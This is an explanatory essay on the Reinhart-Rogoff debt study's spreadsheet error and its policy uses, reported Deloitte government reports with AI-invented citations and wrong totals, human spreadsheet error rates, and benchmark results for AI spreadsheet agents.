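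The main American politician to use the study was Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee. Reinhart testified before his committee on 10 March 2011, at a hearing called "Lifting the Crushing Burden of Debt". According to the House transcript, she said that median growth was about one percentage point lower when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and that "we do not pretend to do causality in our analysis". She then said that later studies at the European Central Bank and the IMF had found that high debt did cause lower growth. The European Central Bank study, which covered 12 countries, put the threshold lower, at 70–80% of GDP.

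Her written statement was more careful about cause, concluding that at high levels of debt the causality runs in both directions. But after giving the median, she wrote that average growth "falls considerably more", without giving the number. This does not fit well with Reinhart and Rogoff's later assurance that they had used only the median in public discussions.

Another witness at the hearing, Maya MacGuineas of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, also cited the study in her written statement. She wanted lower deficits and so had reason to present the finding strongly, but she wrote only that debt of roughly 90% was "correlated with" growth about one point lower. Two witnesses had thus given the committee holding the hearing the cautious version of the finding.

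That caution was missing from Ryan's budget plan for fiscal year 2013, which the House passed in 2012. As Herndon and colleagues quote it, the plan credited Reinhart and Rogoff with "conclusive empirical evidence" that gross debt above 90% of the economy "has a significant negative effect on economic growth". They report that the plan cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth. Reinhart had named two studies that at least attempted to establish causation, but Ryan's plan supported its causal claim with a paper that had not attempted to do so.

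The quoted sentence also contains no growth rate. Politicians repeated the 90% threshold more often than the −0.1% average, so correcting the average did not directly contradict what they had said. Someone would also have had to explain that growth no longer collapsed at the threshold in the corrected figures.

The evidence on Olli Rehn, then the European Commission's senior economic official, is thinner. Herndon and colleagues list him among the policymakers who frequently cited the study. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, reported that he used it to justify the European Union's austerity policies (spending cuts and tax rises meant to reduce deficits). Neither quotes him, so their accounts do not show whether he said that high debt causes slow growth or only that the two are associated.

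### Why the error lasted three years

Reinhart told Ryan's committee that "all this data is in the public domain". The historical series were public and their sources were fully documented, but the posted files did not show how the paper had used the data.

The paper did have critics. In a 2010 briefing cited by Herndon and colleagues, Irons and Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American research group, attacked the idea of a threshold and discussed how demobilisation after the Second World War had distorted the American figures. *The Economist*, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion*, also expressed doubts about basing policy on a simple extrapolation of the results. These were good objections, but they concerned the interpretation of the numbers, not the arithmetic.

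No one had the job of recomputing the result. The proceedings issue did not require it, and journals' data policies were looser than they are now. The congressional committee invited a witness to explain her findings, and its members had no workbook to inspect. Budget drafters could cite a Harvard professor in a leading journal and reasonably think they had done enough. At each stage, people could assume that someone earlier had checked the arithmetic.

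Commonweal gives a less charitable explanation, that policy experts and journalists did not check the result because it confirmed what they already believed. This probably explains some of the enthusiasm, but the paper's opponents, who had every motive to find a mistake, also missed the omitted rows because they did not have the spreadsheet.

A failed replication was also easy to dismiss, because a student who cannot reproduce a result by two eminent economists has most likely made a mistake.

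### A term paper and a spreadsheet

Herndon chose the study for a graduate econometrics course taught by Ash, in which students had to reproduce the results of a published paper. According to the Reuters account that the World Economic Forum quotes, he expected to match the numbers and then challenge the idea that debt caused the slow growth. He never got that far because he repeatedly failed to reproduce the results.

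Pollin doubted Herndon at first, telling Reuters, "I thought, 'OK he's a student; he's got to be wrong'." He pushed Herndon for about a month before accepting that the problem was real. According to Commonweal, other students also tried to reproduce the result, and Ash tried and failed. These repeated failures made it less likely that Herndon had made a mistake, but they did not show what was wrong with the original.

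The group then asked for the working spreadsheet. Reinhart and Rogoff sent it on 4 April 2013, and Herndon and his co-authors posted their critique 11 days later, on 15 April. By then the figure had been in circulation for more than three years. The whole check took longer than 11 days, because the group had done much of the preparation before the spreadsheet arrived. Still, the short gap shows that the delay came much more from lack of access than from the difficulty of the arithmetic.

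Reinhart and Rogoff published two pieces in the *New York Times* on 25 April, and Pollin and Ash replied there on 29 April. The *Errata* followed on 5 May. Throughout this exchange, the critique was an unrefereed working paper. The *Cambridge Journal of Economics* accepted a revised version in November, after comments from four anonymous referees, and published it online in December. Publishing quickly was less risky for the critics than it had been for the original paper, because Reinhart and Rogoff had the same workbook and could confirm the faulty formula within a day.

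An earlier request for the spreadsheet might have prevented some uses of the figure, but not all. Osborne cited it within four months of its release. Ryan's plan for fiscal 2013 came about two years after the working paper, which left ample time to recompute the figure if anyone had been responsible for doing so.

### Whether the paper caused austerity

Herndon and colleagues call it "an indisputable fact" that the study provided "a critical intellectual underpinning" for austerity, whatever its authors intended. Pollin repeats the point in a later article and quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who suggested in June 2013 that no earlier economics paper may have had so much immediate influence on public debate. But a study can dominate public debate without changing a budget. Herndon and colleagues also treat the worldwide reaction to their critique as further evidence of influence. That reaction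 shows the study was famous, but it could have been just as famous if governments had only quoted it to defend decisions they had already made.

Osborne's general policy came before the paper. In a speech at the London School of Economics on 31 October 2008, 15 months before the working paper, Osborne (2008) presented an alternative based on "fiscal responsibility". He drew on a 1984 lecture by Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor, for the principle that monetary policy rather than government spending should manage demand. Simon Wren-Lewis, in his economics blog Mainly Macro (2015), discusses another occasion, on which Osborne said that New Keynesian models, standard models in which prices adjust slowly, had underpinned his and David Cameron's case for relying on monetary policy. Wren-Lewis objects that the same models predict serious trouble when interest rates are already near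 zero, as they were then. If he is right, Osborne used only the part of the models that suited his position.

Osborne could have made the same argument without the 90% figure, because he had other authorities for the claim about debt. In February 2010 he set out his economic programme in the Mais Lecture, an annual address in London. TaxPayers' Alliance's *George Osborne's Mais Lecture* quotes him citing the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, for the view that persistently high public debt reduces long-term growth. Channel 4 News' *Have economists witnessed the birth of 'Osbornism'* reports that he also cited a BIS projection that British debt would reach 200% of GDP within a decade unless policy changed.

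In his lecture, Osborne credited Rogoff with perhaps the most significant contribution to understanding the origins of the financial crisis, according to *Question for the Tories*, an unofficial copy of the text on a football supporters' forum. But explaining how the crisis began is different from setting a threshold for public debt. In *Do not rush to switch off the life support*, Skidelsky and Miller (2010) found little new in the lecture and thought Osborne was returning to an old view of government as the problem.

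Osborne's first Budget, on 22 June 2010, planned to cut the deficit from 10.1% of GDP to 1.1% by 2015–16, with 77% of the effort coming from spending cuts and 23% from tax rises. The Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, reports that he cited the IMF, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other international studies for the view that spending cuts reduce deficits more effectively than tax rises. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper does not address that choice or how quickly a government should act, so even if it had convinced Osborne that debt above 90% of GDP was dangerous, he would have needed other reasons to rely mainly on spending cuts and to move at that pace.

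In early 2010, while Osborne was preparing his cuts, Reinhart told the US Senate that it was premature to start cutting because the recovery was fragile. She reminded Ryan's House committee of that advice in 2011, but by then she was urging political leaders to accept adjustment sooner rather than later.

This makes it unlikely that the paper gave Osborne his policy, though it may still have had a small effect. A respected study can persuade undecided legislators or weaken opposition to cuts, and a government that already wants cuts may then make deeper ones. This kind of influence is hard to detect in the public record. A citation shows that whoever drafted the document knew of the study and expected it to persuade, but not what the government would have done otherwise. Better evidence would be a draft or internal memo showing that a minister changed the size or timing of the cuts after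 reading the paper, but neither Herndon and colleagues nor Commonweal provides one.

### When the citation disappeared

Ryan's next budget, for fiscal 2014, still proposed large cuts, but none of its 68 footnotes cites Reinhart and Rogoff (Ryan, 2013). He released it on 12 March 2013, a month before the critique, and the tax publisher Tax Notes carried the text as *Ryan's Budget Proposal Calls for Tax Code Changes*. An appendix on the benefits of reducing the deficit relies instead on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the legislature's non-partisan forecaster, and on work by the Stanford economists John Cogan and John Taylor. Ryan proposed to spend $4.6 trillion less over ten years than under existing policy and to balance the budget within that time.

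The appendix also contains a new threshold. Ryan wrote that economists "generally caution" that government debt above about 60% of the economy is a problem, but he gave no source. The 90% figure it replaced had at least come with a paper that someone could try to reproduce.

This sequence suggests that other sources could replace the study as support for the budget. It does not prove that the paper never mattered, because by 2013 Ryan had publicly committed to cutting the deficit and would have found it hard to back down. An idea can also keep shaping a document that no longer cites its source.

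The claim that the paper caused American austerity is also weakened by the fact that a House budget resolution does not itself cut spending. Ryan's plan for fiscal 2013, the clearest official use of the study, was therefore a statement of what House Republicans wanted. The $85.3 billion in cuts that took effect on 1 March 2013 came through the sequester, a set of automatic reductions. Ryan called them arbitrary and blamed the president and the Senate for failing to replace them.

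### After the correction

Herndon and colleagues concluded that policymakers could no longer defend austerity by claiming that debt above 90% of GDP consistently causes a sharp fall in growth. Opponents of the cuts quickly began citing the correction. In a June report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *It's Time to Hit the Reset Button on the Fiscal Debate*, Linden (2013) wrote that the argument linking high debt to slower growth "has crumbled" and called for Congress to reverse the sequester.

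A year after the critique, Ryan's plan for fiscal 2015 still promised to balance the budget in ten years, according to the House Budget Committee's *The Path to Prosperity*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Ryan proposes another path to fewer jobs and slower growth* had described his three previous plans as austerity budgets, and its *By Ignoring Economic Reality, Ryan Budget Would Slow Recovery, Cost Jobs* described the new one as more painful in many respects. This was partly because he kept the same target after forecasters had lowered expected revenue by $1 trillion over the decade.

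In Britain, Osborne continued to make his argument after the correction had strengthened his critics' case. Wren-Lewis was still criticising his speeches on the subject in January 2015, when he wrote in another Mainly Macro post that there were good theoretical reasons to think high debt might reduce growth, but that the evidence showed at most a rather weak correlation and no causal effect.

Press accounts of the correction overstated the role of the spreadsheet error. The World Economic Forum's guide attributed the −0.1% figure to "a basic Excel error", although the missing rows account for only about a seventh of the gap between that figure and the corrected one. Checking the formulas would not have fixed the excluded years or the weighting, but a policy adviser who relied on the guide might conclude that it would have been enough.

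Academics have gone on citing the study. Herndon and colleagues found 538 results on Google Scholar in April 2013, excluding work by Reinhart and Rogoff, and the economics index EconPapers now lists 1,515 citations of Reinhart and Rogoff's article. The two services count different things, so the numbers do not give a rate of growth. Nor do they separate approval from criticism or passing mentions. An early list of articles citing the paper includes a 2014 piece about new ways to measure the impact of research. Finding out whether the correction changed how economists use the result would require reading the citing papers and sorting them by date and by their position on the 90% line.

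## Reported cases of AI-produced analysis in government and company decisions

Since 2025, several governments have found faults in reports that consultants wrote for them with some help from language models. The best-documented cases involve Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. Some of the faults are citations of books or articles that do not exist. A reader can discover these with a library search, and the conclusion they support may still be right for other reasons. Other faults are wrong numbers, which mislead people about the size of a cost or a saving, and only these closely resemble the 2010 spreadsheet error.

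| Deloitte report | Price | Main faults | Evidence that a model was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing of Wellington City Council, November 2025 | NZ$435,000 | Double-counted staff, overstated pay | The mayor's word |
| Merger of three universities in Western Australia, October 2026 | A$166,000 | Wrong cost totals, invented sources | Deloitte's disclosure in the report, covering research, summaries and proofreading |
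| Australia's compliance system for jobseekers, July 2025 | A$440,000 | Invented sources, faulty summary of a court case | Deloitte's letter to the government |
| Health staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | Nearly C$1.6 million | Invented sources | A newspaper investigation |

In the two cases with wrong numbers, nobody has shown that a model produced those numbers.

### Wellington's 330 surplus staff

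In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, commissioned Deloitte to look for savings. The council released the report on 25 November. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte concluded that the council employed 330 more people than it should, based on its number of full-time employees per 1,000 households. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of $33.9 million.

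*Mayor* (Wong, 2026) describes several errors in the calculation. Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group that campaigns for lower taxes. A paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 added that Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and had overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. Deloitte had also assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate.

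The council paper put a more accurate surplus at 284, which is 46 positions, or 14%, below the original number. That figure does not allow for other assumptions that might be wrong. The remaining surplus depends on the analytic choice to judge a council's proper size by its number of households.

The Public Service Association (PSA), the union for council workers, objected to that choice as soon as the report came out. It told RNZ that Wellington provides services many other councils do not, such as social housing, and that 22,000 people commute into the city each day. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If 330 positions were 18.5% of the workforce, the council had about 1,780 staff and Deloitte's benchmark was about 1,450. Allowing 10% more staff for Wellington's extra duties would reduce the surplus from 330 to about 185, a much larger change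 than the council's correction, and allowing 23% more would eliminate it.

An independent recomputation from payroll records would have caught the double-counting and the full-time salaries, but it would have kept the household benchmark if it followed Deloitte's method. The council was far better placed to recompute Deloitte's figures than readers of the 2010 debt study were to recompute that study's, because it employed the staff in question. Even so, the paper listing the errors came nine months after the report.

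There is little evidence that a model wrote any of the report. Andrew Little, Wellington's mayor, said in a radio interview on 1 September 2026 that "large chunks" were "written by AI", but he did not say which ones. The week before, a Deloitte spokesperson had stood by the report's conclusions and said only that the firm uses AI tools "where appropriate" and that a human has to sign off any analysis. The errors do not show whether a model was involved, since people also double-count staff and use old data.

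It is also unclear whether the figure of 330 changed anything. When the report came out, Prosser said that the council would "critically assess everything" in it, and the Public Service Association (PSA) pointed to fine print warning readers not to base decisions on assumptions that still needed validation. The council had already removed 58 roles in the preceding months. On 7 September 2026, after the errors were public, it decided to abolish 141 roles and create 94, a net loss of 47 jobs. In *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), the PSA complains that the council spent heavily on "an AI-penned report" in the same year, but attributes the cuts to budget constraints. The council may have wanted savings whatever the report concluded, as Osborne may have with his austerity programme.

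### Wrong totals in Western Australia

The Western Australian government paid Deloitte for a cost-benefit analysis of merging the University of Western Australia, Curtin University and Murdoch University. On 12 October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* reported that the analysis found the benefits would far outweigh the costs.

Four days later, *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as 'nonsense'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported criticism of Deloitte's assumptions, its "nice round numbers" and reference errors that appeared to be AI-generated. The first complaint about made-up references had appeared on Reddit, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Deloitte called the errors minor. By 22 October, the government had demanded changes (*Revise and resubmit*, Times Higher Education,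 2026).

Guardian Australia then found that some of the sums in the appendix were wrong. In one case, two costs for a merger of only Curtin and UWA added up to A$659 million, but Deloitte printed a total of A$399 million, which was 39% too low.

Finding the wrong total in the Western Australia report required no data or code, because the report gave both the costs and their total. Readers could have caught the wrong average in the 2010 article's long-run table the same way, but it escaped notice for three years. The Western Australia error lasted about two weeks after the first press report, perhaps because the references had already made readers suspicious.

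The state government said it had been told that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings. This could be true if Deloitte's calculation used the right total and somebody copied a wrong one into the appendix. But if the calculation used A$399 million, any benefit-cost ratio based on it would be 65% too high. Rerunning the calculation would show which happened.

Even the worse possibility might not reverse the conclusion. If, for illustration, the same proportional error affected the claim that the merger would pay for itself 16 times over, the corrected ratio would be about ten, and the merger would still look like an excellent investment. The assumptions about benefits therefore matter more than the addition, just as the excluded years and the weighting mattered more than the missing rows in Reinhart and Rogoff's 2010 paper. Correct totals would also not answer the objection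 to the A$7.6 billion plan that Lucas and Guthrie (2026) raise in their title, *Magic pudding. Deloitte’s three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover*.

Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. Those uses could explain the invented references, but they do not include adding up costs, so the wrong totals may be human errors.

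The government asked for a quick refund, and Deloitte was to correct and reissue the report. On 25 November, Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reported that the state had suspended Deloitte from government work.

### How invented sources entered an Australian government report

Australia's federal government had a similar dispute with Deloitte a year earlier. Officials later released the correspondence under freedom of information law, and it shows in unusual detail how an AI model's mistakes got into a finished report.

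The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers on benefits who do not meet their obligations. The department wanted to know whether the computer system behind the framework worked as intended, and Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

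Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. With the employment department's consent, it had used a set of tools based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to format the citations. For the citations, they supplied the list of sources and the draft references, and asked for the references to be completed in a standard style.

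When a reference is incomplete, a language model can easily fill the gap with words that are likely in that position, whether or not they describe a real publication. The final report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. She had published blog posts with similar titles and, in 2017, a real book on the rule of law. One of the invented books appeared in references on five pages.

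A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, who put them to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August, seven weeks after the final report. The journalist's enquiry, which is in emails the department released, also questioned the use of a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had got the title wrong and cited the article in support of certain design principles for the system, although, according to the enquiry, Carney argues against excessive conditions on benefits. A library search would find the article, so only someone who knew or read it could spot the apparent mismatch between its argument and those principles.

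Deloitte and the employment department disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied six days later that Deloitte had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price.

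Deloitte also gave inconsistent accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies but had missed some errors. On 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia accepted in *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

On 26 September Deloitte sent a new version of the report with corrected citations, a revised summary of the court case and edited wording. It also added a mention of the agreed use of AI for code analysis to the methodology, and confirmed that its findings and recommendations had not changed. However, correcting a reference does not test the finding it was meant to support, and the public argument had been almost entirely about references.

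The computer code analysis mattered more to the department's question. If a model misread a rule in the code, the review could have approved a system that penalised people wrongly. The correspondence contains no evidence that this happened. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review of the documents, but the letters do not mention anyone repeating the code analysis. Having engineers repeat it without seeing the first results would be equivalent to an independent recomputation.

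### Missing calculations in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, whose health service was short of nurses and doctors, published a 526-page staffing plan by Deloitte. The plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring, according to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use after more false citations*. Six months after publication, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that the plan contained at least four citations of papers that did not exist or appeared not to exist.

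Deloitte cited two of the invented papers to support claims about cost. It cited one for the claim that paying staff to stay would cost less in the medium and long term than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as a co-author, told The Independent that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Deloitte cited the other for the claim that local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, listed as an author, said that the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed.

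In these two cases an invented source is almost the same as a wrong number, because the citation took the place of a calculation. Local recruitment may well be cheaper, since it avoids relocation costs, but an official who wanted to know how much cheaper, or whether the saving was larger than a retention bonus, would have found no data behind the claim. In 2010 Reinhart and Rogoff at least had a spreadsheet they could send. Here no one could have rerun the analysis or recomputed the result independently, and the first useful check was to look for the cited paper.

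The false citations named real researchers in the right field, as Paoli (2025) also notes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. This made the citations hard to spot by reading. One linked to an unrelated article on a real journal's website.

The Independent first described the errors as probably AI-generated. Its follow-up, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, attributed them to AI without that qualification. Deloitte stood by its recommendations. According to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*, the company acknowledged that the citations were wrong, and the province asked it to check its work.

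Deloitte helped write the government's response to the newspaper's investigation, according to internal emails cited in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026). As the title indicates, a public watchdog had concluded by August 2026 that it could not investigate the firm. Deloitte was already working on another staffing question for the province, which had chosen it in June 2025 to review how many nurses the health service needed.

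### Why the known cases give no error rate

These are only the cases that somebody caught. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many AI-assisted reports exist and how many have faults that nobody has noticed. Ten known cases could come from 20 faulty reports if readers caught half of them, or from 1,000 if they caught one in a hundred.

Deloitte's prominence is also only weak evidence that its work is worse than its competitors'. The firm sells many reports to governments, which often publish them, and after the first scandal journalists had a reason to examine its other work. Stanciuc notes that two of its main rivals, KPMG and PwC, had similar problems with AI-written reports in 2026. The problem also extends beyond consultants. In September 2025, Radio-Canada reported false citations in Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord, a provincial plan for schools. *Fake citations,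 nonexistent studies*, by the journalist Ananya Bhattacharya (June 2026), collected five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations had reached official or quasi-official documents.

Invented sources are probably overrepresented among the known cases because outsiders can find them. Anyone can search for a book title, and a researcher will notice if a paper credited to her is one she did not write. But an outsider needs payroll data to find a double-counted employee, and the code to find a formula that leaves out five rows. Guardian Australia could catch the wrong total in Western Australia only because Deloitte had printed the numbers that went into it.

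Company decisions are harder still to study. When a firm closes a branch or sets a price based on a model's analysis, it seldom publishes that analysis, and journalists generally cannot get it through freedom of information law. The firm's own staff may be the only people who could recompute its results, and they have little reason to announce any mistake they find.

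## Error rates in human spreadsheets and in analyses written by models

To estimate an error rate, researchers have to check analyses that nobody has complained about. They have done this with human spreadsheets since the 1980s, so there is a baseline for judging language models.

### How researchers count errors

In laboratory studies, participants build a spreadsheet from a written problem, and researchers compare the result with a known answer. In field audits, inspectors examine spreadsheets that organisations already use. There is no answer key, so the inspectors have to judge each formula, sometimes with help from the person who wrote it.

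Both kinds of study often report a cell error rate, the percentage of cells that contain an error. The rate depends on whether researchers count copies of a mistake. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) recommends counting a mistake only in the cell where it originated, but other researchers count every affected cell. If someone wrote an averaging formula that left out some rows and copied it across four debt bands, the first method would give one error and the second would give four.

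*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. Field audits tend to give lower rates. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) puts the rate at 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells in 50 working spreadsheets, depending on the definition of an error. Most estimates fall between roughly 1% and 5%. Professional programmers have similar error rates, with faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in the four large collections of code inspections that Panko cites.

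*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment that found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. By contrast, Panko cites research on other tasks in which novices made about twice as many errors as experienced people.

### From a wrong cell to a wrong result

A low cell error rate can still make a large spreadsheet unreliable. If each of *n* formulas has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

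1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each formula in a spreadsheet has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of containing at least one error. That chance is about 63% if the error rate is 1%, and over 99% if it is 5%.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they cluster. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 spreadsheets in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. If errors always came in blocks of ten, 100 cells would have only ten separate chances of error, and the 87% would fall to 18%. The calculation therefore works best for formulas that someone wrote separately. Errors also cluster by author. Powell and his co-authors found no errors in five spreadsheets from a small consulting firm, while at another organisation two spreadsheets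 had no errors and two others had 22 and 44.

Panko's table of intensive audits, most of them by commercial firms, shows errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. Companies may be more likely to pay for an audit of a large or troublesome spreadsheet, which would raise the figure. Powell and colleagues audited another 25 and found errors in 16, or 64%. Their sample may be biased toward fewer errors, because volunteers chose which of their own spreadsheets to submit.

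The developers of the 25 spreadsheets confirmed 117 errors, but 47 of these had no effect on any result, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Leaving out Austria and Denmark in 2010 also had no effect on the average for the top debt band. But four of the 117 errors changed a result by more than 100%, and the largest was over $100 million.

Cell error rates also leave out most analytic choices. Powell and colleagues acknowledged that their audits could not detect mistakes in how someone had formulated a problem, although these may matter most. An auditor counting wrong cells in Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook would have recorded the short formula ranges and the miscopied New Zealand figure. The auditor would not have counted the country weighting as an error, and might not have counted the excluded years, although these two choices mattered far more.

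### What makes a spreadsheet error harmful

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has collected public reports of spreadsheet disasters for two decades. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, cleaned up this archive, added recent cases and classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. ChatGPT proposed the initial groups, and the two researchers then went through the cases by hand. (A small inconsistency survived: one table lists six cases of deliberate manipulation and another lists five.)

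Of the 121 incidents, 35 involved formulas or logic, 19 data entry and 17 the handling of data, such as copying or sorting. These 71 cases include the 2010 debt study. Many of the others involved no wrong number, as when spreadsheets were published with personal data in hidden rows. Neither this collection nor the reported AI cases can be used to calculate an error rate, because both contain only failures that became public.

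Thorne and Collins argue that the harm from a spreadsheet error depends much more on the decision the spreadsheet supports than on the error's size or type. In 2012, a risk model at JPMorgan divided by a sum instead of an average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this kind of mistake can halve the result. The error made the bank's trading positions look safer than they were. The bank's inquiry also found that staff had approved the model under pressure and maintained it by copying and pasting.

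The British government's attempt to award the £9 billion West Coast rail franchise, also in 2012, failed after officials mishandled inflation, passenger numbers and the guarantees required from bidders. The government refunded about £40 million to the four bidders, and press reports put the possible total cost to taxpayers at £300 million. Most of these errors were in the model's assumptions, so rechecking its arithmetic would not have exposed them.

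By contrast, a spreadsheet error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue. Publicised disasters cannot properly test Thorne and Collins's argument, because harmless errors rarely make the news, but the audits by Powell and colleagues are consistent with it. The audits also suggest that organisations do not reserve their best work for the most important decisions. One of the best spreadsheets the researchers saw scheduled staff at a medical practice, while a financial firm was calculating tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and prone to error.

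### Giving a model the students' exercise

In the 1990s, Panko and a colleague gave students a short exercise called the Wall Task. The students had to build a spreadsheet to price a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, in either lava rock or brick. Two workers each earn $10 an hour for three eight-hour days, and the bid must include 20% on top of wages for benefits and a 30% profit margin. The correct bids are $1,684.80 for lava rock and $1,372.80 for brick.

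In one of Panko's spreadsheet experiments, 35% of 102 undergraduates made at least one error, and 2.2% of all cells were wrong. Over half of the errors were omissions, such as forgetting the number of workers. That mistake alone would lower the lava-rock bid to $1,310.40, which looks as believable as the correct price. Only 3% of the errors were mechanical, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell, compared with 23% in another of his experiments.

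In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) gave the same exercise to Excel AI, an add-on for ChatGPT. In one run, it returned the right bids as plain numbers, and a follow-up request produced a near-perfect spreadsheet with working formulas. In another run, the follow-up produced a damaged file in which some formulas were wrong and others were missing.

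This is the most direct comparison available, but it provides little evidence about current systems. Grossman and colleagues made only a handful of runs with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The exercise has also been in print since 1999, so it may have been in the model's training data.

### Benchmarks with larger workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) contains 321 tasks based on real business data, in workbooks that average 12 sheets. An agent might have to complete a bank's financial model or find and fix errors that experts planted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight models tested, though newer models have since overtaken it.

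| Task | Average number of cells to change | Target cells with the right value | Workbooks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 66 | 92% | 53% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 90% | 34% |
| Finding and repairing errors | 657 | 50% | 12% |

A workbook counts as correct only if every cell matches the experts' version, including cells that needed no change. The model's overall accuracy was 35%, which includes chart-making tasks that are scored differently.

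Errors cluster strongly in the financial modelling scores. If 10% of 1,165 cells had been wrong independently of one another, virtually no workbook would have been perfect, but about a third were. One likely reason is that a wrong formula also makes every value calculated from it wrong, and the benchmark counts all of those cells as errors. The 10% is therefore not comparable with the human rate of 1–5%, which usually counts each mistake once.

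In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill gaps in a banking workbook. It used textbook definitions, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares, so an accountant reading a description of the method would have found nothing to correct. But the formulas referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells were correct.

The repair tasks were the hardest. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the best older model found all 12 errors planted in a simple spreadsheet, but success on a small example did not carry over to workbooks of this size.

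### Building a financial model from nothing

*MBABench* (2026), published in May, found that performance fell sharply once a task needed more than a few linked calculations. In October, *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) released 101 new tasks that require agents to design the whole workbook. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. They tested about 20 agents, including ones based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

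The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. A pass required both correct answers and good workmanship, such as clear labels and formulas that someone else could follow, so the 16% does not measure numerical accuracy alone. Judged only on whether it answered every question about a workbook correctly, the most accurate agent succeeded on 59% of tasks of medium or greater difficulty and 45% of the hard ones. There were only 20 hard tasks, so 45% means nine workbooks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

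Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong answer and assigned it a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit figure that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Unusable or incomplete file | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
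| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product exceed 100% |

The missing loan payment closely resembles the 2010 coding error because both calculations stopped too soon. Such mistakes are now rare among the strongest agents. Building errors and unusable files caused 13% of failures among agents based on Claude and GPT models, compared with 47% among other agents. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures.

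This affects which checks are worth doing. Rerunning the analysis would repeat the salary mistake, but recomputing it independently would probably catch it, because someone would read the instructions again. The problem with the profit comparison is harder to catch. If the agent's written method defined profit that way, an accurate recomputation would give the same misleading answer, and only someone who questioned the definition would notice.

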